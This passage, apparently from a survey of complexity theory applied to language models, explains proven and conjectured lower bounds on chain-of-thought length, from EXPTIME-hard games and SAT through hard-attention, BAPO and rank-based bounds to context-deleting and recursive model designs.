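That question is artificial, but chess on an n × n board is hard for the same reason. Generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, so a polynomial-time translation can turn any question in EXPTIME, including the one about programs, into a chess position with the same answer. If chains of polynomial length were enough for chess, they would be enough for all of EXPTIME, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go under the Japanese rule for repeated captures is also EXPTIME-complete.

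The translation can make the question longer, which weakens the bound. If a question of m symbols became a position of m² symbols, the bound for positions of length n would be only about 2 to the power √n steps. That still grows faster than any polynomial, but n would have to reach 10,000 to give the same bound as the one above for n = 100.

If the rules limit a game to a polynomial number of moves, as a scaled-up version of the fifty-move rule in chess would, the problem is in PSPACE, because a computer can explore one line of play at a time and store only that line.

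### Bounds that depend on P being smaller

Saving memory in this way does little to shorten a chain of thought, because the text only grows and keeps every line of play the model explores. But nobody has proved that a solver must explore so many lines. Polynomial chains fail for the hardest problems in PSPACE only if PSPACE is larger than P, and for NP-hard problems such as SAT only if NP is larger than P. The assumption about PSPACE is safer, because PSPACE contains NP and could be larger than P even if P and NP were equal.

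The obvious way to solve SAT in a chain is backtracking. The model sets the variables one at a time, and when a clause becomes false, it goes back and changes the latest choice that it can. Take the formula

(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or c) and (not a or b or not c).

Trying "false" before "true" each time gives this trace:

| Line of the chain | a | b | c | Result |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
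| 1 | false | false | not set | clause 1 is false |
| 2 | false | true | not set | clause 2 is false |
| 3 | true | false | false | clause 3 is false |
| 4 | true | false | true | clause 4 is false |
| 5 | true | true | false | clause 3 is false |
| 6 | true | true | true | every clause is true |

There are eight possible assignments, but the trace has only six lines because lines 1 and 2 each rule out two. Ruling out several assignments in one line can greatly shorten the trace on large formulas, but in the worst case the number of lines still grows exponentially.

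The solution takes only three tokens, and anyone can check it against the four clauses. Xia and colleagues use this difference to prove that models that imitate a search algorithm can solve exactly the problems in NP with polynomially many tokens. But their theorem counts only the tokens on a single successful path, here the choices in line 6. A real chain also contains the failed attempts, unless the model guesses right every time, so the theorem doesn't give polynomial-length chains for SAT.

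P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, even though AI systems had just proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. According to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks the original question still needs new mathematical methods.

### The exponential time hypothesis is false

P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial chains, so researchers relied on the exponential time hypothesis to get an exponential bound. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in fewer than about 2^(cn) steps, where 3-SAT is the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three parts. Taking the square root of this number of steps would then give chains of at least about 2^(cn/2) tokens.

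In October 2026 AI systems at two companies refuted the hypothesis. OpenAI announced its result on 26 October. The next day came Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), in which the notation o(n) stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Both algorithms go beyond finding out whether a solution exists and count all the solutions. Both companies also produced proofs that a computer can check in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. As Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, explains, the running time in OpenAI's Lean version is a polynomial multiplied by 2 to the power of a constant times

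n × (log log n)² / √(log n).

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. For any positive c, however small, the running time therefore eventually falls below 2 to the power cn. A chain can imitate the algorithm step by step if the arithmetic is precise enough, so 3-SAT does not need exponentially long chains in the strict sense. Claims that it does, including the many that cite the hypothesis, are no longer supported.

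But P and NP may still differ, and chains for 3-SAT may have to grow faster than any polynomial. Popular AI gives 2 to the power √n as an example of growth between polynomial and exponential. At n = 10,000, this is about 10³⁰.

The new algorithm is also useless in practice. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates from the algorithm's parameters that, on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, it just tries every combination. For comparison, the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Older randomised algorithms that take about 1.31ⁿ steps are much faster on real inputs. At n = 100 they need around 500 billion steps, compared with 10³⁰ for trying every combination. The refutation therefore removes an asymptotic lower bound but does not shorten the chain for any formula that a person could type into a prompt.

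### A separate model for each input length

The time hierarchy argument applies to a single program that handles inputs of every length, so it doesn't cover nonuniform models, which may have different weights for each input length. A counting argument can show that some problems are hard even for these models.

A yes-or-no question about 20 bits has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. Each input can have either answer, so there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 such questions. Describing a circuit of 30,000 gates takes about 34 bits per gate: 4 for the type of gate and 15 for the source of each of its two inputs. That comes to 1.02 million bits, so there are at most 2 to the power 1.02 million such circuits, and they can compute the answers to only a negligible fraction of the questions. Claude Shannon used this argument in 1949 to show that almost all questions about n bits need circuits with about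 2ⁿ/n gates.

The result also applies to chains of thought, because a polynomial-size circuit can compute one forward pass of a polynomial-size transformer. A circuit of size polynomial in n and t can therefore generate t tokens. If a problem requires exponentially large circuits, it also requires exponentially long chains.

A model of fixed size cannot compute every function, even with an unlimited chain. A trillion 16-bit parameters can take at most 2 to the power 1.6 × 10¹³ combinations of values, and each combination computes at most one function if the software always picks the top-scoring token. There are more yes-or-no functions than that on inputs of just 44 bits. Li and colleagues' transformers avoid this limit only because their position encodings grow with the chain and add new information at every step.

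These hard questions are tables of answers with no pattern, which people don't normally ask language models about. Finding a hard question with a short description is much more difficult. Complexity theorists have long been unable to prove that any problem in EXPTIME lies outside P/poly, and none of the 2026 proofs described here does so. These theorems therefore don't rule out a different transformer for each size of chessboard, each playing perfectly with polynomially long chains. Hardly anyone expects this, partly because it would imply that EXPTIME equals PSPACE.

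At least one problem beyond EXPTIME has a concrete bound. The problem is to decide which sentences about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers are true, when they are written in a simple language that can express "the next number". In 2002 Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that any circuit that correctly decides all such sentences of up to 610 symbols has at least 10¹²⁵ gates. By a rough count, a transformer with a trillion parameters would need more than 10⁵⁰ tokens for some of them. Unusually, this bound applies to a single input size and to every possible setting of the weights.

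### Chains that follow fixed rules

Mathematicians can prove more when they limit what a chain may contain. Suppose each line must follow from earlier lines by resolution, a rule that lets us conclude "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". To show that a formula has no solution, the chain must reach a contradiction.

A failed backtracking trace can be turned into a proof of this kind. If we add the clause (not a or not b or not c) to the formula above, line 6 of the trace also fails. Clauses 1 and 2, which made the first two lines fail, combine to give "a". The clauses that made lines 3 and 4 fail give "not a or b", and those for lines 5 and 6 give "not a or not b". These last two results combine to give "not a", which contradicts "a".

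In 1985 Armin Haken proved that some formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs. His example is based on the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. The formula has one variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, and its clauses require that every pigeon has a hole and that no two pigeons share one. With eleven pigeons and ten holes, there are 110 variables and 561 clauses. The length of the shortest resolution proof that these clauses contradict each other grows exponentially with the number of holes.

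Haken's theorem doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, and it applies to any chain that writes out a backtracking search. For example, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, trained a model on backtracking traces for SAT, and backtracking has proven exponential worst cases. If a chain can use counting, however, one line is enough, because eleven is more than ten. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that a small addition to resolution also avoids the exponential length. If the rules allow abbreviations for combinations of variables, the proof becomes polynomial. It uses the abbreviations to turn an arrangement of n + 1 pigeons in n holes into one of n pigeons in n − 1 holes, and repeats this step until two pigeons have to share one hole.

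Nobody knows whether some stronger set of rules gives short proofs for every formula without a solution. Cook and Robert Reckhow proved that such rules exist only if NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check. Most experts doubt that the two classes are equal.

The algebraic version of P versus NP, which also restricts the allowed steps, concerns computing the permanent of an n × n matrix using only additions and multiplications. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November 2026. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least like e to the power (log n)⁴ᐟ³, up to a constant in the exponent. This bound grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ, which is roughly the number of operations the best known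 method takes. A chain that writes one sum or product per line would need at least as many lines as the bound. The theorem doesn't cover a chain that also works with the individual digits of the numbers.

### Worst cases and actual questions

All these lower bounds concern the hardest inputs of a given length, and they do not establish how common those inputs are. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, because formulas from checking chips or software have structure that a solver can exploit.

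Tests of language models provide little evidence about worst cases. Xia and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 100 instances of vertex cover, the NP-hard problem of choosing a few points in a network so that every link touches one of them. When the prompt contained only sample questions and answers, the model solved none without its reasoning mode and two with it. When the prompt also included a step-by-step depth-first search, the model solved 31 in reasoning mode. Because changing the prompt raised the score, the first two results don't establish a complexity barrier. The 31 successes don't contradict any theorem, since the instances all had a limited size.

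*LLM Complexity* (2026) found a weak correlation between average output length and a task's worst-case running time for each of five open-weight models. The twelve tasks ranged from sorting, which takes about n log n steps, to the NP-hard subset-sum problem. The models may have guessed or used shortcuts, or the test cases may have been easy.

Mathematical proof is the clearest example of a hard general problem with solvable instances. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most k symbols is NP-complete if the input length includes k, so if P and NP differ, no method with polynomially long chains solves every case. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of certain functions in number theory, do not exist. Mathematicians had tried to rule them out for decades. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了*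 (2026) reports that the original proof took eight pages and that Ben Green of Oxford later shortened it to five. If a page holds 3,000 characters from an alphabet of 50, there are more than 10 to the power 25,000 possible five-page texts, so the model plainly didn't find the proof by checking them all.

Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, took the existence of such proofs as a strong hint that P and NP differ, because this one was so easy to check and so hard to find. This is weak evidence, because the delay shows only that human mathematicians found the search hard. P ≠ NP is a claim about every possible method, and in this case a different method succeeded.

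An approximate answer may also need a much shorter chain than an exact one. The travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard. But a polynomial-time method known since 1976 always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that going from one city to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Other problems are hard even to approximate, such as the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid in n dimensions nearest to a given target. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, lists among an OpenAI model's results a proof that it is hard even to get within a polynomial factor of the smallest distance.

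Most of the bounds describe how chain length grows with problem size and have no direct consequences for any single size. The theorem about n × n chess, for example, gives no minimum chain length for the ordinary 8 × 8 board. Chess on that board has a finite number of positions, so in theory a huge table could hold the right move for each one.

### Predicting failure from complexity

Despite these limits, some researchers have used complexity theory to predict that language models will fail at particular tasks. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) is a widely reported example. Its argument starts from an estimate that a transformer performs about N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, whatever the prompt's content, where d is the length of the model's internal lists of numbers. Sikka and Sikka measured a small Llama model and found that it performed exactly 109,243,372,873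 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens.

They conclude from this that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or more, where n is smaller than N, the model will "unavoidably hallucinate". They cite the time hierarchy theorem in their proof and reason that a task needing more than N² × d operations cannot be finished in that many.

That is true of a single forward pass, and the TC0 limit on transformers without a chain is even stricter. But a chain adds a forward pass for every token, and polynomially long chains are enough to solve every problem in P, including those that take n³ steps.

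Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models briefly, without a proof, and doubt that reasoning helps, partly because each step still has the same limited complexity. They overlook that small steps add up, which is why a chain of thought works. They also say that token budgets are far too small for many complex tasks. This is right for tasks that need exponentially long chains, but for cubic tasks it depends on n and the budget.

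Some of their examples, such as multiplying two n × n matrices, are easier than they suggest. The school method takes n³ multiplications. The prompt has to contain both matrices, so N is at least 2n², and N² is far larger than n³. For n = 100, the method needs a million multiplications, while N² is at least 400 million. Volker Strassen found a faster method in the late 1960s, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI has proved the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4.

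Another example is listing every string of k tokens from a set of n tokens, where the output itself is exponentially long. The number of such strings is nᵏ, which takes few steps to calculate, although Sikka and Sikka claim that a model cannot find this number either.

Their better example is about checking answers, where one AI agent has to verify another's claim to have found the shortest route through n cities. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to compare. A method from 1962 that reuses the results for smaller groups of cities needs only about 420 million steps, but that number also grows exponentially with n. If P and NP differ, no agent can check every such claim with a chain of polynomial length. Some claims may still be easy to check, for example when a simple calculation shows that no shorter route is possible.

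The time hierarchy theorem supports a more careful version of their conclusion. Tomlinson and colleagues note that for any fixed polynomial limit on the length of the chain, some problems in P need a longer one. They add that almost no proofs of this kind exist for specific problems in P, such as finding a path through a network.

Even where a bound holds, a model can avoid giving a wrong answer. Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* cites OpenAI researchers who argued in a separate paper that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. Admitting uncertainty takes only a few tokens, however hard the question is.

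Landymore also quotes Vishal Sikka as telling WIRED that the limitation applies to a "pure LLM" and that components built around the model can overcome it. For matrix multiplication, the model can write and run a short program. For chess on an n × n board, outside software doesn't remove the difficulty, because that software would take exponential time too.

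## Easy problems that still need chains as long as the input

A laptop can count the 1s in a million bits or find a path through a road network almost instantly. Such problems are well inside P, but some may need long chains, and their running time gives almost no information about how long the chains must be.

Simulating a chain of t tokens on an input of length n takes about t² + n² steps, so a lower bound on running time gives a lower bound on t only if it is above n². For natural problems in P, nearly all the proven bounds are close to n, the time it takes to read the input, which a transformer can do without a chain. For example, to decide whether n bits are all 1, it needs only one attention head that attends to a 0 if there is one.

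Lower bounds for easy problems must therefore come from the limits of the network itself. Researchers have proved such bounds by showing that each token of the chain can receive only limited information about the input. Their proofs use simplified models of attention, and the results depend on the model chosen.

### Fixing bits until the output is settled

Amiri and colleagues use a strict version of hard attention, in which each head reads only the highest-scoring position and a fixed rule breaks ties. Merrill and Sabharwal's heads can instead average over all tied positions. Amiri and colleagues also keep the number of layers and heads constant as the input grows, but their other assumptions are generous. Each input length may have its own transformer, with internal lists of any size, arbitrary position encodings and an unlimited vocabulary for the chain.

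The proof uses restrictions, which fix some of the input bits and leave the rest free. Amiri and colleagues proved that if the chain grows more slowly than the input, some restriction leaves, say, 90% of the bits free and still forces the same output whatever values those bits take.

The first stage of the proof covers only the input and builds on a 2020 result by Michael Hahn. Each head gives its highest scores to certain symbols at certain positions, and if those symbols are present, it attends only to them. Fixing a small share of the input bits can therefore keep the heads from attending to the rest. The proof chooses these bits at random to show that a suitable choice exists. Once they are fixed, every number inside the network at an input position depends on at most c of the remaining free bits, where c does not grow with n.

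The second stage fixes the chain one token at a time. The network computes the first chain token at the last input position, so fixing at most c bits per layer makes that token constant. For each later token, the earlier ones are already constant. For each head, some position can reach the highest score over all choices of the free bits. If that position is in the chain, the head will attend to it anyway. If it is in the input, its score depends on at most c free bits, and setting them to the right values makes the head attend there. With H heads in each of L layers, each additional chain token requires fixing at most c × H × L bits. A chain of t tokens therefore requires at most c × H × L × t bits, which is a vanishing share of the input if t grows more slowly than n. The answer is the last token, so it is now constant too.

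This gives linear growth, but the slope may be tiny. In the proof, each layer multiplies c by at least 2ᶜ + 1, so c goes from 1 to at least 3, then 27, then about 3.6 billion. For a model with three layers and one head, the proof guarantees at best one chain token per 11 billion input bits.

### Parity, products, medians and paths

Flipping any single bit changes the parity of a string, so no restriction determines it while even one bit is free. A chain for parity must therefore grow in proportion to n, and the chain described earlier, with one state per bit, is as short as possible up to a constant factor. In training runs, models still succeeded when the chain left out up to about two of every three states. The theorem also applies to majority (whether more than half the bits are 1), because the answer is still undetermined when 90% of the bits are free.

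To recognize a regular language, a hard-attention transformer needs either no chain or one whose length grows linearly with the input. It can tell without a chain whether a string contains two 1s in a row. It needs a linear chain for every regular language outside AC0, the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits can solve without majority gates. These languages include parity and the puzzle of the five cups.

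If the chain consists only of dots, the number of dots needed to compute parity must grow faster than any polynomial in the input length n. Amiri and colleagues also give a construction that uses about 2ⁿ dots. Each dot's position compares the input with one of the 2ⁿ possible strings, and a final step looks up the parity of the string that matched. Writing down intermediate results instead of dots reduces the chain to n tokens.

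Multiplication contains a parity problem. In the schoolbook layout for two n-digit binary numbers, the middle column has about n products of single digits, and the middle digit of the answer is the parity of the sum of those products and the carries. Fixing a small fraction of the input digits does not determine this digit, so computing it requires a chain of linear length. Addition has no such column, and hard attention can compute each digit of a sum without a chain.

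The school method of multiplication takes about n² tokens. A chain based on a fast Fourier-type transform takes about n log n, which is within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound. Small two-layer models trained on such chains got at least 99.8% of products right for numbers of 8 to 16 digits. The theorem applies when the model has to give the middle digit directly. If a model writes out the whole product, the digits it has already written could in principle serve as a chain. Amiri and colleagues have numerical evidence that those digits don't help, but no proof.

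Finding the median of n numbers also requires a chain of linear length, and listing the smaller half in increasing order is enough. For example, to find the second smallest of 7, 3, 9 and 5, the model writes 3, then 5, and stops.

Reachability, the problem of one-way streets, is at least as hard as parity because a network can encode a string of bits. Draw two points, "even" and "odd", before the first bit and after each bit. A 0 connects even to even and odd to odd, while a 1 connects even to odd and odd to even. For 1011, the route from the first "even" point goes to odd, odd, even and odd, which are the states in the earlier parity table. A path from the first "even" to the last "even" exists only if the number of 1s is even. The chain must therefore grow in proportion to the number of streets times the logarithm of the number of junctions, which is roughly the input's length in bits.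 A breadth-first search, which explores the network outwards from the starting point, achieves this length.

### How much information crosses a cut

Tomlinson and colleagues start from a different bottleneck. Cut the text at any point into a prefix and a suffix. The network processes the prefix without access to the suffix, because attention only reaches backwards. Later positions can then learn about the prefix in two ways: from summaries that earlier positions have computed, or by attending to individual tokens. The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), a model that the same researchers introduced in 2025, limits both. It has three parts:

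- The prefix oracle turns the prefix into a summary of a bits.
- The attention function scores each prefix token in the light of the suffix, and the b tokens with the highest scores cross the cut.
- The suffix oracle receives the summary, those b tokens, the whole suffix and the position of the cut, and outputs the next token.

Each part may be any mathematical function, however hard to compute, but the answer must be right for every cut and every way of breaking ties. A problem is BAPO-easy if constant values of a and b are enough for inputs of all lengths, and BAPO-hard otherwise. For a chain of thought, a BAPO produces each token from the text so far. The vocabulary must not be much larger than the input's, because otherwise a single token could hold a huge count.

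Majority is BAPO-hard, and the reason is the pigeonhole principle. Let the summary be one bit, and take three prefixes and two suffixes:

| Prefix | Followed by 001 | Followed by 011 |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 4 of 6 are 1s: yes | 5 of 6 are 1s: yes |
| 011 | 3 of 6 are 1s: no | 4 of 6 are 1s: yes |
| 001 | 2 of 6 are 1s: no | 3 of 6 are 1s: no |

A one-bit summary has only two possible values, so at least two of the prefixes share a summary. For any two prefixes, one of the suffixes gives them different answers. If the summary has *a* bits, 2ᵃ + 1 prefixes are enough to guarantee that two of them share a summary.

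The attended tokens could still distinguish the two prefixes, so the proof pads all the prefixes with the same 0s and 1s, in equal numbers, at the positions where those tokens score highest. All b tokens that cross the cut then come from the padding. Each new chain token can change the scores, so each step may require more padding, but the padding fits as long as the chain grows more slowly than the input. The model then generates the same chain and the same answer for both inputs, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

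Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that majority needs a chain whose length grows linearly with the input, for any constants a and b. Counting the padding gives a minimum of about n / (2²ᵃ⁺² × b) tokens. This minimum is n/16 if a and b are both 1, but only one token for every 42 million input bits if both are 10.

They prove linear bounds for two other problems by the same method. In triplet matching, the input is a list of n numbers, and the question is whether two of them plus the last one sum to a multiple of a given modulus. The proof uses a + 1 possible last numbers, each with its own matching pair that the prefix may or may not contain. This gives 2ᵃ⁺¹ prefixes, too many for 2ᵃ summaries to distinguish. For reachability, the prefixes are bundles of parallel paths, and the proof swaps their connections. The chain must grow in proportion to the number of connections.

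### Chains that match the bounds, and a shorter one

A chain can compute majority by keeping a running count of the 1s in binary. Each count takes about log n tokens, so the total is about n log n, slightly above the lower bound. If each count fits in one token, as it would in practice for inputs of ordinary length, about n tokens are enough.

The upper and lower bounds on chain length coincide for triplet matching. For each number in the list, the model writes the partner that would complete a triplet with it and the last number, then whether that partner is in the list. If the list is 8, 3, 6, the last number is 1 and the modulus is 10, the chain is "1, no, 6, yes", because 3 + 6 + 1 = 10.

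The construction for reachability rewrites a list of all n points each time the search moves to a new point, so it uses up to about n² tokens. This matches the lower bound when the network has about n² connections, but not when it has far fewer.

Some BAPO-hard problems are too hard for a single token but can still be solved with chains much shorter than the input. In pointer chasing, the input is a list of n numbers, each giving a position in the list, and the task is to start at position 1 and follow the pointers k times. In the list 4, 7, 1, 6, 3, 2, 8, 5, position 1 points to 4, position 4 to 6 and position 6 to 2, so for k = 3 the chain is "4, 6, 2". The problem is BAPO-hard when k grows with n, for example as √n, but k tokens are always enough. A list of a million pointers with k = 1,000 needs at most 1,000 tokens.

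### Copying the input to get around the limits

Because its parts can be arbitrary functions, a BAPO can solve any yes-or-no problem with a chain of n + 1 tokens, including problems that no computer program can solve. The chain copies the input, so the text contains two complete copies. Wherever the cut falls, one side has a whole copy, and the function on that side can produce the answer and send it across using at most one bit. A BAPO could judge any position in n × n chess this way, although real transformers need exponentially long chains for that.

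The lower bounds are still valid because they hold even for this overly powerful model. However, upper bounds mean little in this model, and no problem can have a lower bound above n + 1.

Tomlinson and colleagues repair the model by requiring self-consistency, which means that a BAPO must be able to compute the summary of a prefix from a shorter prefix, using the same prefix oracle. This reflects how a transformer extends its earlier results as it reads further. Suppose the cut falls inside the second copy of the input and the summary is supposed to contain the answer. The prefix oracle must also work when a second cut splits the first copy, and then neither side of that cut has a whole copy. The rule has to apply to the same oracle repeatedly, because otherwise writing the input three times would restore the loophole.

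The repaired model is weaker, so the linear lower bounds still hold. The constructions for majority, triplet matching, reachability and pointer chasing also still work, because they don't use a summary. The model can still simulate a Turing machine that takes t(n) steps and uses s(n) memory cells, with a chain of about t(n) × max(n, s(n)) tokens.

### Exact lengths for one layer

In *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) found that the minimum chain length for a single-layer transformer with strict hard attention is exactly the rank of the problem. Rank is a quantity that Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler defined in 1989 to study machine learning.

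Rank is defined using decision trees, which read one input bit at a time and branch on its value. A leaf, which gives the final answer, has rank 0. If a node's two branches have equal rank, the node's rank is one higher. Otherwise, it is the larger of the two branches' ranks. The rank of a problem is the lowest rank of any tree that solves it. To check whether all bits are 1, a tree can stop at the first 0, so every node that reads a bit has a leaf as one of its branches, and the rank is 1. For parity, every path has to read all n bits, so the two branches of each node have equal rank, and the tree has rank n. A one-layer, one-head transformer therefore takes one step to check whether all bits are 1 and n steps to compute parity, counting the answer as a step.

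Attention is linked to trees because its scores put all possible pairs of a position and a symbol in order, and the head reads the first pair in this order that the input contains. This is like going down a list of questions such as "Is the fifth bit 1?" and stopping at the first yes. Each chain step yields one yes, and the rank is the number of yeses that the best strategy needs in the worst case. The theorem holds for any model width and any arithmetic precision.

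Finding the position of the k-th 1 in a string takes exactly k steps once n is at least k² + k, which is 110 bits for k = 10. Pointer chasing, which Barceló and colleagues call iterated composition, takes exactly k steps when n is greater than 2k. Their construction uses internal lists of just six numbers. It represents position i by cos i and sin i, so the score for positions i and j is cos(i − j), which is 1 only when they are equal. Extra heads can shorten some chains by at most a factor equal to the number of heads, but they don't shorten the chains for these two problems once the input is long enough.

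### Composing functions with more layers

Ordinary questions can require composition too. Answering "When is the birthday of Chopin's father?" requires finding the father and then his birthday. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved that a single layer with softmax attention cannot reliably compose two functions if their domain is larger than the layer's parameters. They also showed that for repeated composition, a one-layer model needs a chain that grows at least as fast as √n.

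Extra layers can replace chain steps. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) considers L functions applied in sequence, each taking the previous result and part of a final query as input. A Transformer can compute the final result with L + 1 layers and no chain, or with one layer and L chain tokens. In both cases, its width only needs to grow like a power of log n. With L layers and no chain, the width must grow like a power of n.

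The proof depends on the order of the prompt, which lists the functions in reverse order of use and ends with the query. When the network processes the function it will need last, it does not yet have the information that determines which of the function's values will matter. By the time it has the query, it has too few layers left to trace the values one after another. If every position could also attend to later ones, about log L layers would be enough.

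This was the first proof to show, without relying on a conjecture such as TC0 being smaller than NC1, that a chain helps transformers with several layers. It also covers softmax attention. But it bounds the size of the model, not the length of the chain. When Chen and colleagues write that a task becomes "exponentially easier" with a chain of thought, they are comparing a power of log n with a power of n.

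The exponent of n is also extremely small. A two-layer model is certain to fail if the product of its number of heads, the size of each head and the bits per number is at most n^(1/256). For a prompt of a million tokens, this threshold is about 1.06, which every real model exceeds. The threshold reaches 1,000 only for prompts of 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens.

### Where the abstractions disagree

The simplified models sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same problem. The last column of this table is for transformers that can average over many positions and whose precision grows with log n.

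| Problem | Strict hard attention | BAPO | Averaging, log n precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | linear | no chain | no chain |
| Majority | linear | linear | no chain |
| Order of five cups | linear | no chain | more than log n, if TC0 is smaller than NC1 |
| Reachability | linear | linear | more than log n, if L does not contain it |

Parity is hard under strict hard attention because each head reads only one position, so the heads can miss a bit that changes the answer. It is easy for a BAPO because the prefix oracle can compress everything before the cut into one bit, "even" or "odd", and the suffix oracle can combine that bit with the rest of the input. It is also easy with averaging, because a head that averages all n bits obtains the share of 1s, and therefore their number. A small network can then compute the parity if its size can grow with n.

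The order of the cups has 120 possible values and fits into seven bits, so very little information has to cross the cut. But computing those seven bits takes a long series of dependent steps, which the BAPO model does not count.

The BAPO bound for majority requires the summary to have constant size. If the summary could hold about log₂ n bits (20 for a million-bit input), it could contain the count, and no chain would be necessary. Strict hard attention rules out counting for a different reason, which is that it cannot average.

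Neither bound for majority therefore limits what softmax transformers can express, nor does the hard-attention bound for parity. Amiri and colleagues argue that their results are still relevant because training rarely finds the solutions that averaging allows. On parity, multiplication, median and reachability, flipping one input bit often changes the answer, and earlier work by Hahn and Mark Rofin showed that transformers can represent such problems only with weights that are very hard to find by training. Tomlinson and colleagues cite their own tests, in which deployed models did little better than guessing on long majority questions when reasoning was off or at its minimum. This evidence suggests that trained models need chains for these problems, but it does not prove that the chains must grow linearly with the input. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some other type of transformer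 could learn much shorter ones.

### No bound here is exponential

For chains that can contain intermediate results, none of these lower bounds grows faster than the length of the input in bits. The only lower bound that exceeds every polynomial applies to chains of dots. A linear chain can still take a lot of compute, since a question of 100,000 tokens may need a chain of similar length, but the chain only doubles in length when the question does.

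Proving stronger lower bounds would be difficult. In the strict hard-attention model, a chain can simulate a Turing machine with about one token per step. A proof that reachability needs n² tokens would therefore prove that it takes about n² steps on a Turing machine, and complexity theorists have struggled to prove bounds of this kind even for NP-complete problems.

The copying loophole rules out superlinear bounds in the original BAPO model. No one yet knows whether any problem needs a superlinear chain in the repaired model. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest reachability as a candidate. For a network with n points and 3n connections, the known lower bound grows like n, while the best construction takes about n² tokens.

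## Whether other ways of organising the computation avoid long chains

The lower bounds discussed so far apply to a model that writes one chain and keeps all of it in its context. Software can instead delete text that the model no longer needs, give subproblems to fresh copies of the model, or run many chains at once. A model can also compute with its internal numbers without writing anything, or hand a task to an ordinary program.

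To compare these designs, we need to distinguish three quantities. Total tokens include everything the model writes, even text that software later deletes. Active context is the text the model can attend to at one moment. Serial steps are layers of computation that must run one after another because each depends on the result of the one before.

In an ordinary chain of thought, the number of tokens, the active context and the number of serial steps grow together. A chain of t tokens on a question of n tokens has an active context of up to n + t tokens, and a model with L layers takes about L × t serial steps to produce it. Each alternative reduces at least one of these quantities, but none reduces the computation that a problem requires.

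### Deleting finished work

An ordinary chain of thought keeps every dead end of a search. In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark the working they no longer need. The model writes one marker before a subproblem, another between the working and the result, and a third after the result. When the third marker appears, software deletes the working and the markers, leaving only the result. Subproblems can be nested.

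In theory, a PENCIL model can simulate a Turing machine that takes T steps and uses S cells of tape, with a total number of tokens proportional to T and an active context proportional to S. The model writes one step after another, as in an ordinary chain, and occasionally writes a snapshot of the tape so that software can delete everything before it. If a snapshot takes 1,000 tokens, writing one after every step would multiply the total by about 1,000. The model therefore writes a snapshot only when the text is more than twice as long as the snapshot would be, so the snapshots increase the total by only a constant factor.

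An active context of polynomial size is therefore enough for every problem in PSPACE, including the two-player game version of SAT. The model explores one line of play, keeps the result and deletes the rest. This does not reduce the total number of tokens or serial steps.

In the experiments, small transformers learned to imitate search algorithms. With ten variables, deletion reduced the longest text from 151,661 tokens to 649 for the SAT game, and from 13,804 to 2,507 for ordinary SAT. Accuracy on ordinary SAT was 100% with deletion and 50%, the same as guessing, without it. On a logic puzzle about five houses and their owners, accuracy was 97% with deletion and 25% without it. But these models all had a window of 2,048 tokens, and the researchers cut off any text that did not fit, so the scores show what happens when an ordinary chain runs out of room. In a separate test on small SAT games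 with no window limit, the models with deletion still learned with less computation.

### A fresh context for each subproblem

Yang and colleagues (2026) gave their recursive models two operations, call and return. A call pauses the current context and starts a new one that contains only a subproblem. A return closes the new context and adds its answer, without the working, to the paused one.

One of their training puzzles asks which of five scientists will join a project. Four of its rules concern Alice and Carol:

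1. Alice joins or Carol does not.
2. Alice does not join or Carol does.
3. At least one of them joins.
4. At least one of them does not join.

A simple search starts like this:

| Step | Active context | What the model does | Contexts waiting |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | the puzzle | calls "Alice joins" | 0 |
| 2 | Alice joins | calls "Carol joins too" | 1 |
| 3 | Alice and Carol join | finds rule 4 broken, returns "no" | 2 |
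| 4 | Alice joins, one "no" | calls "Carol does not join" | 1 |
| 5 | Alice joins, Carol does not | finds rule 2 broken, returns "no" | 2 |
| 6 | Alice joins, two "no"s | returns "no" | 1 |
| 7 | the puzzle, one "no" | calls "Alice does not join" | 0 |

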